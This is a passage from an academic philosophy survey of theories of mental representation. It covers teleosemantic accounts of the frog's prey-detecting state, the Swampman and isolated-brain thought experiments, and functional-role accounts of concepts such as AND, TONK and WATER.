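In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske replaced the learning period of his earlier theory with functions. In this version, a state represents a condition if selection or learning recruited the state to cause a movement because it indicated that condition. He kept his strict standard for information, so a state indicates a condition only if the state never occurs without it.

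This theory can't easily assign the content "fly" to the frog's state. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, the state indicated both flies and small dark moving things, and selection could have recruited it to indicate either. If some of those things were specks of dirt, the state did not indicate flies in Dretske's strict sense, so selection could not have recruited it to indicate them. That leaves "small dark moving thing" and the patterns of light that such things produce.

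Dretske had already noticed the problem in 1986, in the case of marine bacteria that need water with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacteria leads them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings if the function of their internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

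Dretske's 1986 solution requires that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If the list of cues can always grow, no fixed set of cues can be the content. Barry Loewer replied that the list stops growing when the animal dies. The requirement also rules out unlearned perception, and Ewert reports that young toads distinguish prey from other objects right after metamorphosis, without any experience of catching prey. In 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content, but he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This implies that what a toad represents cannot explain its first snap, which removes one of the main reasons for attributing content to the toad.

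Millikan starts from how an animal uses a state. On her theory, representations pass from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system, and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that aim and launch the tongue. The content depends on the consumer's function and how past consumers managed to perform it. The tongue mechanisms have the function of supplying food, and they succeeded when the state occurred and there was food where the tongue went. The state therefore represents that there is frog food at a certain place and time.

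The place matters because Millikan's theory assigns contents to whole systems of signals. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, the length and direction of one part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar. Other bees use the dance to choose where to fly, and find nectar only if this correspondence holds. The rule that connects dances with locations gives each dance its content, even a dance that no bee has performed before. Similarly, a frog's state can represent food in different places, depending on where the object appears in the frog's visual field.

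On this theory, a state does not have to be reliable to represent something. The frog's state could represent food even if most of its triggers were inedible, provided it led to food often enough for the frog to benefit. The theory also avoids the problem that a thought may correlate better with "horse or cow" than with "horse", because a correlation counts only if it explains the consumer's success. It also explains why the frog's state is about something in the pond and not about the frog's own retina, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither retinal images nor reflected light can feed a frog.

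However, success depends on much more than food. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is about to eat the frog. Neander argued that Millikan's theory therefore gives the state an absurdly detailed content, along the lines of "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the visual system must receive information about whatever the state represents, and that it receives none about infections or crows. This reply needs a notion of information loose enough to include food, which the frog can't see as such, but strict enough to exclude uninfected food, and such a notion is hard to find. The sight of a small dark moving thing makes it more likely that food is present, but normally also that uninfected food is present. Manolo Martínez has argued that the visual system can detect such specific conditions in the sense that Millikan's reply requires.

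Papineau begins with desires. He holds that a desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing, and that a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If a desire for food and a certain belief together lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that condition would make the trip succeed. The claim about desires has obvious exceptions, since nobody's ancestors gained anything from a desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau can reply that such desires combine concepts that acquired their contents in simpler desires and beliefs, though he would need to explain how.

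Since a frog may have no beliefs or desires in this sense, Papineau held in 1998 that its state has no determinate content. In 2016 he proposed a more general theory. Catching an insect, digesting it and surviving are all effects of the tongue's movement, but other organs also contribute to digestion. The tongue mechanisms on their own contribute only the catching. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that Papineau concludes the state represents a flying insect, but asks why the tongue mechanisms' own task is to catch flying insects rather than, say, non-poisonous flying insects. The frog has no other organ for avoiding poisonous ones, so Papineau may have the same difficulty as Millikan.

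On Neander's theory, a visual state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to, where responding to something means changing because of it. The frog's visual system changes because something is small, dark and moving, not because it is nutritious, and evolution can't have selected the system for a sensitivity it never had. So on her theory the frog's state represents a small, dark, moving thing, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake.

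Neander thinks this is the right result. It seems odd to her to say that a healthy frog misrepresents a pellet when its visual system is working as it should. People with healthy brains do make mistakes, but she attributes these to learning and inference, which can reach false conclusions even by sound methods. Frogs can still misrepresent on her theory. One with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is not a small dark moving thing, or even its own legs. Ewert found similar behavior in toads after damage to the pretectal thalamus.

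A theory of this kind has more trouble than Millikan's in explaining why the toad's state represents the object and not the light on its retina, because the visual system responds to both. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Several critics, including Artiga and Carolyn Price, doubt that this condition is consistent with the rest of her theory. Ewert's recordings give her some independent support. In freely moving toads, cells in the tectum respond to an object's actual size, whereas cells in the retina respond to the size of its image, which changes with distance. The toad's state therefore doesn't correspond to any single image size. It might still correspond to a long list of combinations of image size and distance cues, so the recordings don't rule out every content that concerns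 the light.

The theories of Neander, Millikan and Papineau have different implications for the same events. The table shows whether the state would be true in each event under each theory.

| Event that accompanies the state | "Small dark moving thing" (Neander) | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Flying insect" (Papineau, 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly passes | True | True | True |
| An edible wingless beetle crawls past | True | True | False |
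| A pellet rolls past | True | False | False |
| A damaged frog sees a large hand | False | False | False |
| An electrode triggers the state as an edible white moth happens to pass | False | True | True |

Paul Pietroski invented a case that sharpens the difference between Millikan's and Neander's theories. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that a place is free of snorf, because acting on it helped the kimu by keeping them away from snorf. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would approach a group of them if one carried a red flag. Neander's theory implies that the state represents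 red, which seems much closer to the truth.

Millikan accepts the result and argues that a state need not represent what causes it. She says a tortoise can see something as food, although being nutritious is not a visible property. Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. I agree, but the red flag suggests that it isn't the kimu's reason. The case also shows that explaining why a response evolved can differ from explaining what an animal is doing when it responds.

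### Shea's theory of tasks

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, which is an advantage for describing brains, where many areas send signals back and forth. Shea begins with the outcomes that a system has the function of producing, which he calls task functions. A system must be able to produce such an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of outside conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome. Shea also allows functions that come from design.

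On Shea's theory, the system must achieve the outcome by means of inner states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlation. A frog catches flies from different directions and in different light, and its ancestors survived because they could too. The frog's inner state correlates with prey at a particular place, and the frog uses this correlation to aim its tongue. Shea's theory therefore seems to give the state a content close to the one Millikan or Papineau would give it.

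The other relation is structural correspondence, in which the relations among inner states mirror relations among things outside. The frog's tectum might be an example. Lettvin and colleagues found that each of the four groups of fibres ends in its own layer of the tectum, and each layer forms a continuous map of the retina. When they cut the optic nerve and let it grow back, the fibres returned to their proper layers and roughly to their old places. But a map matters only if the animal uses the relations between points on it. If each point just triggers a movement towards one place, the frog is using many separate correlations, and it makes no difference which points are neighbours. Lettvin and colleagues suggested that cells in the tectum might use nearby points to determine which parts of an image belong to one object. If so, the frog would also be using the map's structure.

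Some critics think Shea's conditions for representation are so easy to meet that too many systems count as representing things. His theory may also assign overly detailed contents, since success at a task, like the success of Millikan's consumers, depends on many conditions at once.

### Is there a single right answer?

Fodor argued that theories based on selection can't choose between these contents. Suppose that the flies in the frog's pond are the only small dark moving things there. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, and it is equally correct to describe the frog's mechanism as a detector of either. If the content depends on which description someone prefers, the theory has not explained it in naturalistic terms.

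Neander pointed out that the problem remains even if some small dark moving things are not flies, because selection usually favours a whole chain of effects. A change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes might let them take up more oxygen, which lets them graze on higher ground, where they eat better and so have more young. Selection would then favour the change for all of these effects. Likewise, frogs caught flies by responding to small dark moving things, and got food by catching flies. Each step helps explain why frogs have the mechanism today.

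Millikan and Neander can each choose one step, since Millikan looks at what the consumer needs and Neander at what affects the visual system, but it is hard to justify one choice over the other. Nicholas Agar tried to avoid choosing by combining the candidates, so that the state represents small dark moving frog food. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that if a theory combines every relevant property, the resulting content is as implausible as the contents that worried Millikan's critics.

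Artiga's own proposal adds a step to Millikan's theory. His main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and steer it towards them, and which catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. If we assume for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes, the explanation of its success involves several properties that tend to occur together, such as being a mosquito, being small, having wings and being nutritious. On his proposal, the neurons represent the property that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small does not explain why it has wings or is nutritious, so the neurons represent a mosquito. By the same reasoning, bees that collect water to cool their hive represent water, because being water explains why the stuff is liquid and why it cools the hive as it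 evaporates.

This is an attractive way to choose between properties without appealing to anyone's preferences, but real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why an aphid is nutritious just as well as being a mosquito explains why a mosquito is. Artiga concedes that the content would then be something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and considers this reasonable, since "bug" is roughly accurate.

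The concession is more serious than Artiga suggests. He says toads snap at bits of cardboard because the toads falsely represent a fly, but Ewert counts beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes among the prey that fit a toad's category. On Artiga's theory, the toad's state should therefore represent a long list of species. If an edible beetle from another continent arrived in the toad's garden, the toad would misrepresent it, even though it looked like the other beetles and fed the toad just as well. The contents "food" and "small dark moving thing" both avoid this result, so it is not clear that the property with the most explanatory power is the one represented.

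Bergman argues that philosophers should accept some indeterminacy instead of trying to remove it all. Vague words show that meaning can survive it. Nothing settles exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but a man with a full head of hair is plainly not bald, and people communicate well with the word. The frog's state is indeterminate in a similarly limited way. Its possible contents range from what the frog can detect to what benefits it, and they do not include helicopters. Bergman acknowledges that "bald" differs in having clear cases on which everyone agrees, whereas some animals' states may have none.

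His positive argument begins with the experts' disagreement about what a correct theory should say about the frog. Those who want content to make sense of an animal's behaviour favour "food", while those who want it to reflect what the animal can tell apart favour "small dark moving thing". Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has several contents, each useful for a different purpose. Disagreement among experts is usually weak evidence that a question has no answer, since they may just not have found it yet. But here the two sides largely agree about how the frog's visual system works, what triggers it and why it evolved. They disagree mainly about which of these facts should be called "content", and further discoveries about frogs seem unlikely to settle that.

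If Bergman is right, there is no simple answer to whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. It is mistaken if the content is "food" and correct if the content is "small dark moving thing". Error is still possible, because a damaged frog that snaps at a hand is mistaken on every serious candidate for the content.

Artiga worries that the indeterminacy would spread to many states in the human brain, including some to which cognitive scientists assign definite contents. Bergman replies that it need not affect human beliefs, because people use beliefs in inferences. A person can believe that there is a fly in the soup, wonder whether flies are edible, and conclude that this one is not food. FLY and FOOD play different parts in that reasoning, which is a reason to assign them different contents. The frog has a single state that leads straight to a snap, and nothing else it does distinguishes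 the content "fly" from the content "food".

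## Swampman and the isolated brain

Teleosemantic theories make content depend on the past, so they have striking implications for a creature that has no past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

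Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise a friend, because he has never met one, and he means nothing by the sound "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson used the story to support, not attack, the view that what people think depends partly on what has caused their thoughts, so that two people could be physically alike and yet think different things. He compared thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of skin can be in the same condition, but only one that got that way from the sun is sunburned. Davidson also thought that Swampman could come to have a mind, given time to acquire a causal history of his own.

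Ruth Millikan had imagined a similar duplicate in 1984. As Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, explains, Davidson was mainly interested in the learning that such a creature lacks, and she was mainly interested in the evolution. Both concluded that the duplicate has no thoughts. Critics later turned the case against teleosemantics. The argument that Mendelovici and Bourget describe goes roughly as follows:

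1. Neither natural selection nor learning has shaped any of Swampman's states.
2. A state that neither of them has shaped has no function.
3. According to teleosemantics, a state with no function has no content.
4. So if teleosemantics is true, Swampman has no thoughts about anything.
5. But his brain states and behaviour are the same as Davidson's, and it is absurd to deny that he has thoughts.
6. So teleosemantics is false.

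For the fifth step, the critics need only claim that Swampman thinks something, such as that the ground is wet, not that he shares all of Davidson's thoughts. Ryder notes in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* that philosophers generally agree that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, whom he has never met.

### Accepting that Swampman thinks nothing

Millikan accepts the fourth step and rejects the fifth. One of her reasons concerns what a science of psychology can cover. Psychologists can study a few people and learn about the rest because humans are a "real kind", meaning a group whose members are alike for a good reason. Human genes are copies of earlier human genes, and selection keeps weeding out harmful mutations. Swampman and Davidson are also alike for a good reason, since they have the same inner structure, so anyone could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with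 an accent. But nothing similar connects Swampman with everyone else. Millikan accepts that if humans salivate, Davidson probably does, and that if Davidson does, so does Swampman. But she points out that being human is not what makes Swampman salivate.

Millikan thinks belief and thought are kinds in the same way the human species is, so Swampman's states don't belong to them. His brain isn't for anything. If it would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Nothing makes his use of it correct or incorrect, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely. She concludes that he doesn't think at all.

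The remark about soup assumes that functions come from history, which some critics deny. The argument about kinds does not assume this, but it seems too strong. A doctor could treat Swampman with the drugs that work on other people, because drugs act on the body's present chemistry. Millikan would reply that no physical kind includes Swampman and other people but excludes everything else, since a continuous series of possible objects runs from Swampman to starfish and the Eiffel Tower. But we can generalise about bald men even though baldness has no sharp boundary.

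Her other argument is harder to answer. Suppose content depends on what Swampman responds to now, and not on history. His actual responses can't settle what he is thinking about, because some of them will be mistakes. He might see his supposed wife's sister in the garden, take her for his wife and never find out. So how he would respond in other situations has to count too, but not all of those situations can count. In some, the wife wears a disguise he would never see through. In others, a perfect lookalike has moved to Berkeley from Australia. If Swampman is short-sighted, situations in which he wears glasses should presumably count, but then it is unclear why those in which he uses a telescope shouldn't. Counting only normal situations doesn't help, because Millikan thinks what is normal for human perception depends on history too.

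She concludes that without history, Swampman's dispositions put no limits on what he is thinking about. Her examples don't show that much. They may leave open whether he is thinking of one woman or her double, but they don't make it any more likely that he is thinking of a teapot. History also leaves some contents open, as the dispute about the frog showed.

### Whether imaginary creatures matter

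In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau tries to save teleosemantics without denying that Swampman has a mind. He had once thought that a good theory could overrule the intuition that Swampman has one. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that Swamppeople might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. But cows and pigs are presumably conscious too, and most people think it is acceptable to eat them. Killing people is different because people have plans and relationships. Swamppeople could have neither if their states had no content, yet it would clearly be wrong to eat them.

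Papineau's new reply distinguishes the role that people associate with a word from whatever fills that role. The role of water is to be a colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and H2O fills it. Someone dying of thirst in an imaginary desert would gladly drink a different liquid, XYZ, that filled the same role. This is no evidence against the chemists' claim that water is H2O. Similarly, Papineau holds that states with a history of selection fill the role of belief in the actual world, though other states might fill it in a world with Swamppeople. He thinks that it would be wrong to eat Swamppeople, because the role is what matters morally, and that whether to call their states "beliefs" is a question about how English speakers use the word.

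This reply makes teleosemantics less ambitious. If a state with no history could do everything a belief does, it is hard to see why history should be what makes a state about something. The comparison with water is also imperfect, because being made of H2O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas Papineau admits that a selection history does not give a state its present causal powers. He thinks the history is still informative, just as knowing that a spinning wheel used to be a bicycle helps to explain its quirks. That is a good reason for psychologists to study the history of mental states, but not for identifying content with that history.

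### Explaining the intuition away

Another approach is to explain why Swampman would seem to have thoughts even if he had none. Fred Dretske imagined a whirlwind that happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel. The needle of the copy's fuel gauge might move with the fuel level, but Dretske thought it would represent nothing, since it would not have the function of indicating fuel. He hoped people who agreed about the gauge would say the same about Swampman. But a fuel gauge has only derived intentionality, so a gauge that nobody made or uses might represent nothing even if a brain with no history represented a great deal.

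Ryder compares the brain to a machine that takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. If a hat goes in, the little plastic hat that comes out represents that hat. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob does not represent him, because he was not its template. On Ryder's theory, the cerebral cortex is a machine that evolved to build models of regularities in the world. Davidson's brain contains a model of his house because the house helped to shape it. Swampman's brain contains the same structure, but without a template.

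It still fits the house, so Swampman can use it to find the front door. A hiker could likewise learn about the house from a rock that happened to have the same shape. Ryder thinks this lucky fit explains why it is so useful to talk as if Swampman had contentful thoughts. He allows that Swampman has beliefs and desires, because he thinks a state's causal role in the brain makes it a belief or a desire. But these beliefs have no truth conditions, which means nothing determines how the world would have to be for them to be true.

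Ryder supports this with the case of Swampwoman, who looks like Millikan but whose brain fits the world badly. Few people would say that Swampwoman has many false beliefs about Millikan's cats. They would be more inclined to say this of Millikan if someone scrambled her brain until it matched Swampwoman's. The contrast is convincing for beliefs about particular cats, but less so for simple perception. If Swampman reaches for an apple and his fingers hit a mirror, he will pull back his hand and look for the apple elsewhere, as Davidson would. It is natural to say that he made a mistake and noticed it, but he can't have been mistaken if his state had no truth conditions.

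### Functions without a history

Some philosophers reject the second step of the argument because they don't think functions come from history. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined discovering that the first lions had come into existence suddenly and by chance. He thought people would still be right to say what lions' organs are for. Robert Cummins identifies a part's function with its contribution to what a larger system can do, while John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter appeal to the part's disposition to help the organism survive. On either account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood from the start, and his brain states could have functions too.

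Lalor (1998) argues in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that only history can set a standard for when something has gone wrong. Suppose that Lalor has a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him appears, also clutching its chest. Lalor's heart is failing to do what hearts were selected to do, but he says the duplicate's heart is not failing at all, since there is nothing it is supposed to do. This is hard to believe, because the duplicate is about to die. Someone who ties functions to survival can say that the duplicate's blocked artery is a fault because it will kill the duplicate.

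Michael Tye used a similar idea in a theory of content. He proposed that if nothing designed a creature, its states represent what they track in the place where it has settled, provided that it functions well there. In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) imagines such a creature running away from a harmless slithery animal. Running away wastes energy, so the state that causes it doesn't help the creature function well and presumably isn't about the animal. Then the slithery animals catch a disease that would kill the creature. Running away is now useful, so the state becomes about them, although nothing has changed in the creature's brain or behaviour. Peters uses the case against Tye's account of consciousness, but it is also a problem for Tye's account of content. It is odd that one animal's health should determine whether another animal represents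 it, even if content depends on a creature's surroundings, as many theorists expect.

Lalor still requires a history, but a very short one. Suppose Swampman appears as a copy of Lalor just when Lalor is about to wave away a fly. Swampman begins to wave as well, and at that instant his states are about nothing. If there is a fly in front of him, he follows it with his eyes, and what he sees helps to keep the same brain states going. Lalor thinks this feedback plays the role of selection because it is part of what causes the states to persist, so within moments Swampman is thinking about the fly.

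It is much easier to accept that Swampman has no thoughts for an instant than that he never has any. But a few seconds of feedback does little of what selection does. Selection keeps some traits and eliminates others, whereas the structures in Swampman's brain would presumably have lasted those few seconds without it.

### The first animal with a new state

Papineau conceded that actual Swamppeople would be "a real threat" to teleosemantics. Peters argues that there have been many actual creatures like Swampman in the way that matters. Suppose that a mutation gives an animal a new inner state, which occurs when a snake is near and makes the animal flee. The animal survives and passes the state on. According to teleosemantics, the state can represent snakes in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but represents nothing in the mutant, even though both react to snakes in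 the same way. For every type of representation, some animal must have been the first to have it. Peters adds that gradual evolution makes no difference, because the first representation need only have differed slightly from the state before it.

Graham Macdonald had argued along similar lines in 1989 and raised a further problem. If the mutant's state did not represent snakes, then representing snakes can't be what helped the mutant, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured representation. Teleosemanticists can answer that the state helped the mutant by occurring near snakes and causing the mutant to flee, and that selection can favour this effect before the state counts as a representation. Similarly, the first heart pumped blood before pumping blood was its function.

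Peters's argument shows that Papineau can't dismiss the objection just because Swampman is imaginary. But it doesn't refute teleosemantics, because the intuition that the creature represents things weakens as the creature becomes more realistic. Swampman talks and seems to make plans, whereas the first animal with a new type of state may have had only a simple new reaction. It isn't absurd to say that its state represented nothing yet. Papineau also allows a theory to overrule a few actual exceptions if this makes the theory simpler or more unified, as chemists might do with rare molecules of heavy water. Peters replies that there are many exceptions, one for each type of representation. But each first animal may have thousands of descendants with the same state, so the exceptions could still be a tiny minority.

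Human examples produce stronger intuitions. Some people are born with four types of cone cell instead of three, and some of them can distinguish colours that look the same to other people. It would be strange to say that their extra colour states represent nothing, even if selection never favoured those states themselves. However, selection may have favoured a visual system that adjusts to whatever cones it has. The new states could then get their content from that system, much as a new bee dance gets its content from the rule that connects dances with places. The first animal to represent anything could not have relied on an older system of this kind, but people's intuitions about that animal are also the least firm.

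### A brain in a sealed box

Some tracking theories have no trouble with Swampman. Jerry Fodor's original asymmetric dependence theory has no historical condition, so Swampman's concept HORSE can mean horse from the start. Fodor gave up this advantage when he began to require actual contact with a concept's object.

Mendelovici and Bourget describe a duplicate that is also a problem for theories that don't appeal to history. An exact copy of someone's brain appears by chance in a box in space that keeps it alive. The brain and the world outside the box can't affect each other. It seems that the copy would at first have many of the same mental states as the original, though the two would soon diverge. But the copy doesn't track anything, so tracking theories imply that it doesn't represent anything.

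A tracking theorist could reply that horses would trigger HORSE if someone connected the brain to a pair of eyes. But there are many ways to connect it, and with strange enough wiring teapots would trigger HORSE instead. This is Millikan's problem about which possible situations to consider, and it is worse for the isolated brain than for Swampman, who already has eyes. Copying the original person's wiring would make horses trigger HORSE, but the brain's only link to that person is resemblance.

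A brain in a vat is different because a computer sends it signals, so its states can track what happens in the computer. If some state of the program regularly triggers HORSE, a tracking theory may imply that HORSE represents that state, and that the brain is therefore right when it seems to see a horse. Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham have used intuitions about such brains to argue against tracking theories. Theories based on history can give a different answer if the brain once belonged to someone who rode horses. Moving it to a vat does not change its past, so its thoughts could still be about horses, and false.

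Short-arm functional-role theories, unlike tracking theories, imply that the states of the copy in the box have the same contents as the original's, because a short-arm role depends on nothing outside the system. In the box, HORSE still leads to ANIMAL, and any signal that arrived would have the same effects as in the original brain. The table shows whether each theory allows contentful thoughts in each case.

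| Theory | Swampman, first instant | Swampman, a year later | Isolated brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan: evolution and learning | No | No | No |
| Davidson: the individual's causal history | No | Yes | No |
| Lalor: feedback from the world | No | Yes | No |
| Fodor's original theory: dependence between causes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short-arm functional role | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last theory agrees with the intuitions in every column, but this is little advantage if the intuitions are unreliable. Lalor compares them to the saying that whatever walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. The saying usually works because things that merely resemble ducks are rare, but Swampman is the kind of rare thing for which it might fail. Everyone who has behaved like a thinking person has also had a history, so ordinary experience can't show whether thought requires one.

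The intuition about Swampman has some further support, because the inner states that explain why Davidson steps around a puddle also explain why Swampman does. If aboutness is whatever explains behaviour, that is a reason to give those states the same content. The isolated brain has no behaviour to explain. People may feel sure that it thinks because they notice what their own thoughts are about and assume that a copy of their brain would have the same thoughts. But that follows only if the inside of a brain settles what its thoughts are about, which tracking theorists deny. Swampman is therefore better evidence against requiring a history than the isolated brain is against tracking theories in general. A short-arm theorist who accepts the intuition about the isolated brain must also explain how relations among states inside it could make any of them about horses, which are all outside it.

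## The concepts AND and WATER as tests of functional-role theories

Functional-role theories are at their best with logical concepts such as AND, which causal theories can't explain. On a functional-role theory, a symbol in a person's brain means "and" because of how the person reasons with it. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, describes the pattern. Accepting P and accepting Q jointly lead to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting P and to accepting Q. Logicians write this as rules for bringing a symbol into a line of reasoning and for taking it out again:

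- Introduction: from P and Q, infer P AND Q.
- Elimination: from P AND Q, infer P, and from P AND Q, infer Q.

The rules describe how some thoughts lead to others, without mentioning truth or meaning. To get from the rules to a content, a theorist needs another principle. Chalmers uses a common one, on which a symbol has the content that comes closest to making the inferences preserve truth. For AND, that settles every case:

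| P | Q | P AND Q | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Otherwise introduction would lead from two truths to a falsehood |
| True | False | False | Otherwise elimination would lead from a truth to Q, which is false |
| False | True | False | Otherwise elimination would lead from a truth to P, which is false |
| False | False | False | Otherwise elimination would lead from a truth to two falsehoods |

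This is the usual truth table for "and", and deriving it required no link between AND and anything outside the person.

OR and NOT are harder. A person can infer P OR Q from P, or from Q, so P OR Q must be true whenever either of them is. The elimination rule for OR is reasoning by cases, in which R follows from P OR Q if it follows from P and also from Q. Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that this rule doesn't guarantee that P OR Q is false when P and Q are both false. Suppose a sentence counts as true only if it is provable by logic alone. The rules still never lead from a truth to a falsehood, because whatever follows from provable sentences is itself provable. Neither "It is raining" nor "It is not raining" is provable, so both count as false. But "It is raining or it is not raining" is provable, so it counts as true. The rules are therefore compatible with a true OR sentence that has two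 false parts, and with a sentence and its negation both being false.

A functional-role theorist can repair this by adding rules for denial. Under these rules, anyone who denies both P and Q must deny P OR Q, anyone who denies P must accept NOT P, and anyone who accepts P must deny NOT P. If people should deny only what is false, the usual truth tables follow. The repair stays within the theory because people also deny things when they reason. But the need for it shows that the ordinary rules of inference determine less than they seem to.

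### A role without a meaning

In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the connective TONK to show that rules can't give a symbol its meaning. The rules for TONK let a person infer P TONK Q from P, and Q from P TONK Q, so a person can infer any claim from any other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of inferring "Grass is green tonk grass is not green" from "Grass is green", and then inferring "Grass is not green".

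Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that new rules give a symbol a meaning only if they are conservative. Conservative rules allow no new conclusions in the old vocabulary. The rules for AND pass this test and those for TONK fail it. Truth tables give the same result. The introduction rule requires P TONK Q to be true whenever P is true, and the elimination rule requires it to be false whenever Q is false. When P is true and Q is false, P TONK Q would have to be both true and false, so no content makes the rules preserve truth.

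This seems a good reply, because Belnap's condition concerns only what people can infer from what, without assuming that symbols already have meanings. But the condition may be too strict. Michael Dummett suggested that "Boche", an old insult for Germans, has two rules: one for inferring that a German person is Boche, and another for inferring that a Boche person is cruel. These rules are not conservative, since together they allow someone to infer that a person is cruel from the fact that the person is German, yet the word plainly has a meaning. Timothy Williamson added that people who would never make these inferences still understand the word, which is why it offends them. A theorist could answer that understanding an insult only requires knowing how other people use it. That may be right for words in a shared language, but it is less convincing for concepts, because the theory explains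 a person's concept by how that person thinks with it.

### Which relations count

Two or three rules can't specify the functional role of WATER. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives a more general account, on which an expression's conceptual role is its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, and in linking what people sense to what they do. A thought's conceptual role includes only some of its causes and effects, such as those involved in inferences and decisions, and excludes others, such as the heat it produces in the brain.

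Drawing conclusions is only one part of a functional role. Block's example is the thought that if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal. Combined with the thought that Felix is a cat, it tends to produce the thought that Felix is an animal. Combined with the thought that Felix is not an animal, it tends to prevent the thought that Felix is a cat. If the person wonders whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for evidence that Felix is a cat. A single concept's role is its contribution to the roles of whole thoughts. Block adds that the theorist must describe these tendencies without mentioning what the thoughts mean.

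Gilbert Harman emphasises perception and action. In a passage that Block quotes, he writes that something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. This suggests a role for WATER in which a certain look and feel lead to the thought that there is water, which leads to the thought that there is something to drink and, in a thirsty person, to drinking.

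The main advantage of functional-role theories is that they can distinguish two concepts of the same thing. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is rising and deny that Phosphorus is. Venus causes both concepts, so a theory that appeals only to links with the world has trouble distinguishing them. Fodor and Lepore, who are critics of functional-role theories, describe this in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* as perhaps the basic objection to the alternative. A functional-role theorist can point out that HESPERUS leads a person to look at the sky after sunset, while PHOSPHORUS leads them to look before dawn.

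Differences of this kind matter for explaining behaviour. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, gives the example of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. If the content of his desires depended only on whom they were about, he would have wanted and not wanted the same thing, and nobody could make sense of what he did. In Block's example, the thought "I am in danger of being run over" will make him leap aside, but the thought "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" may not if he has forgotten who he is.

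### Two planets and two liquids

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its lakes and taps. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Everyone on Earth has a duplicate on Twin Earth. (Human bodies contain water, so the duplicates can't be exact, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Block imagines that his trousers are on fire and that he is standing by a swimming pool. He thinks that water puts out fires, and jumps in. On Twin Earth, his duplicate does the same.

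WATER has the same short-arm role in both men, because they receive the same signals, their mental states interact in the same way and their bodies make the same movements. But according to Putnam, Block is thinking about H2O and his duplicate is thinking about XYZ. If so, short-arm roles don't determine what thoughts are about. Short-arm theories ignore everything outside the head, which is why they could give the isolated brain the same thoughts as the original, but also why they can't distinguish these two men's thoughts.

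Some philosophers reject Putnam's judgement and hold that both men are thinking about any clear, drinkable liquid, whatever its composition. This view is much harder to hold about thoughts of individual people. *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block 1993) uses the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, whose counterpart on Twin Earth is a front man for a shy genius who feeds him his lines. Block's thought that Feynman was a genius is true. Block's duplicate has a thought with the same short-arm role, but it is false, even though the two men have always received the same signals. The thoughts must be about different people, so the argument does not depend on judgements about water.

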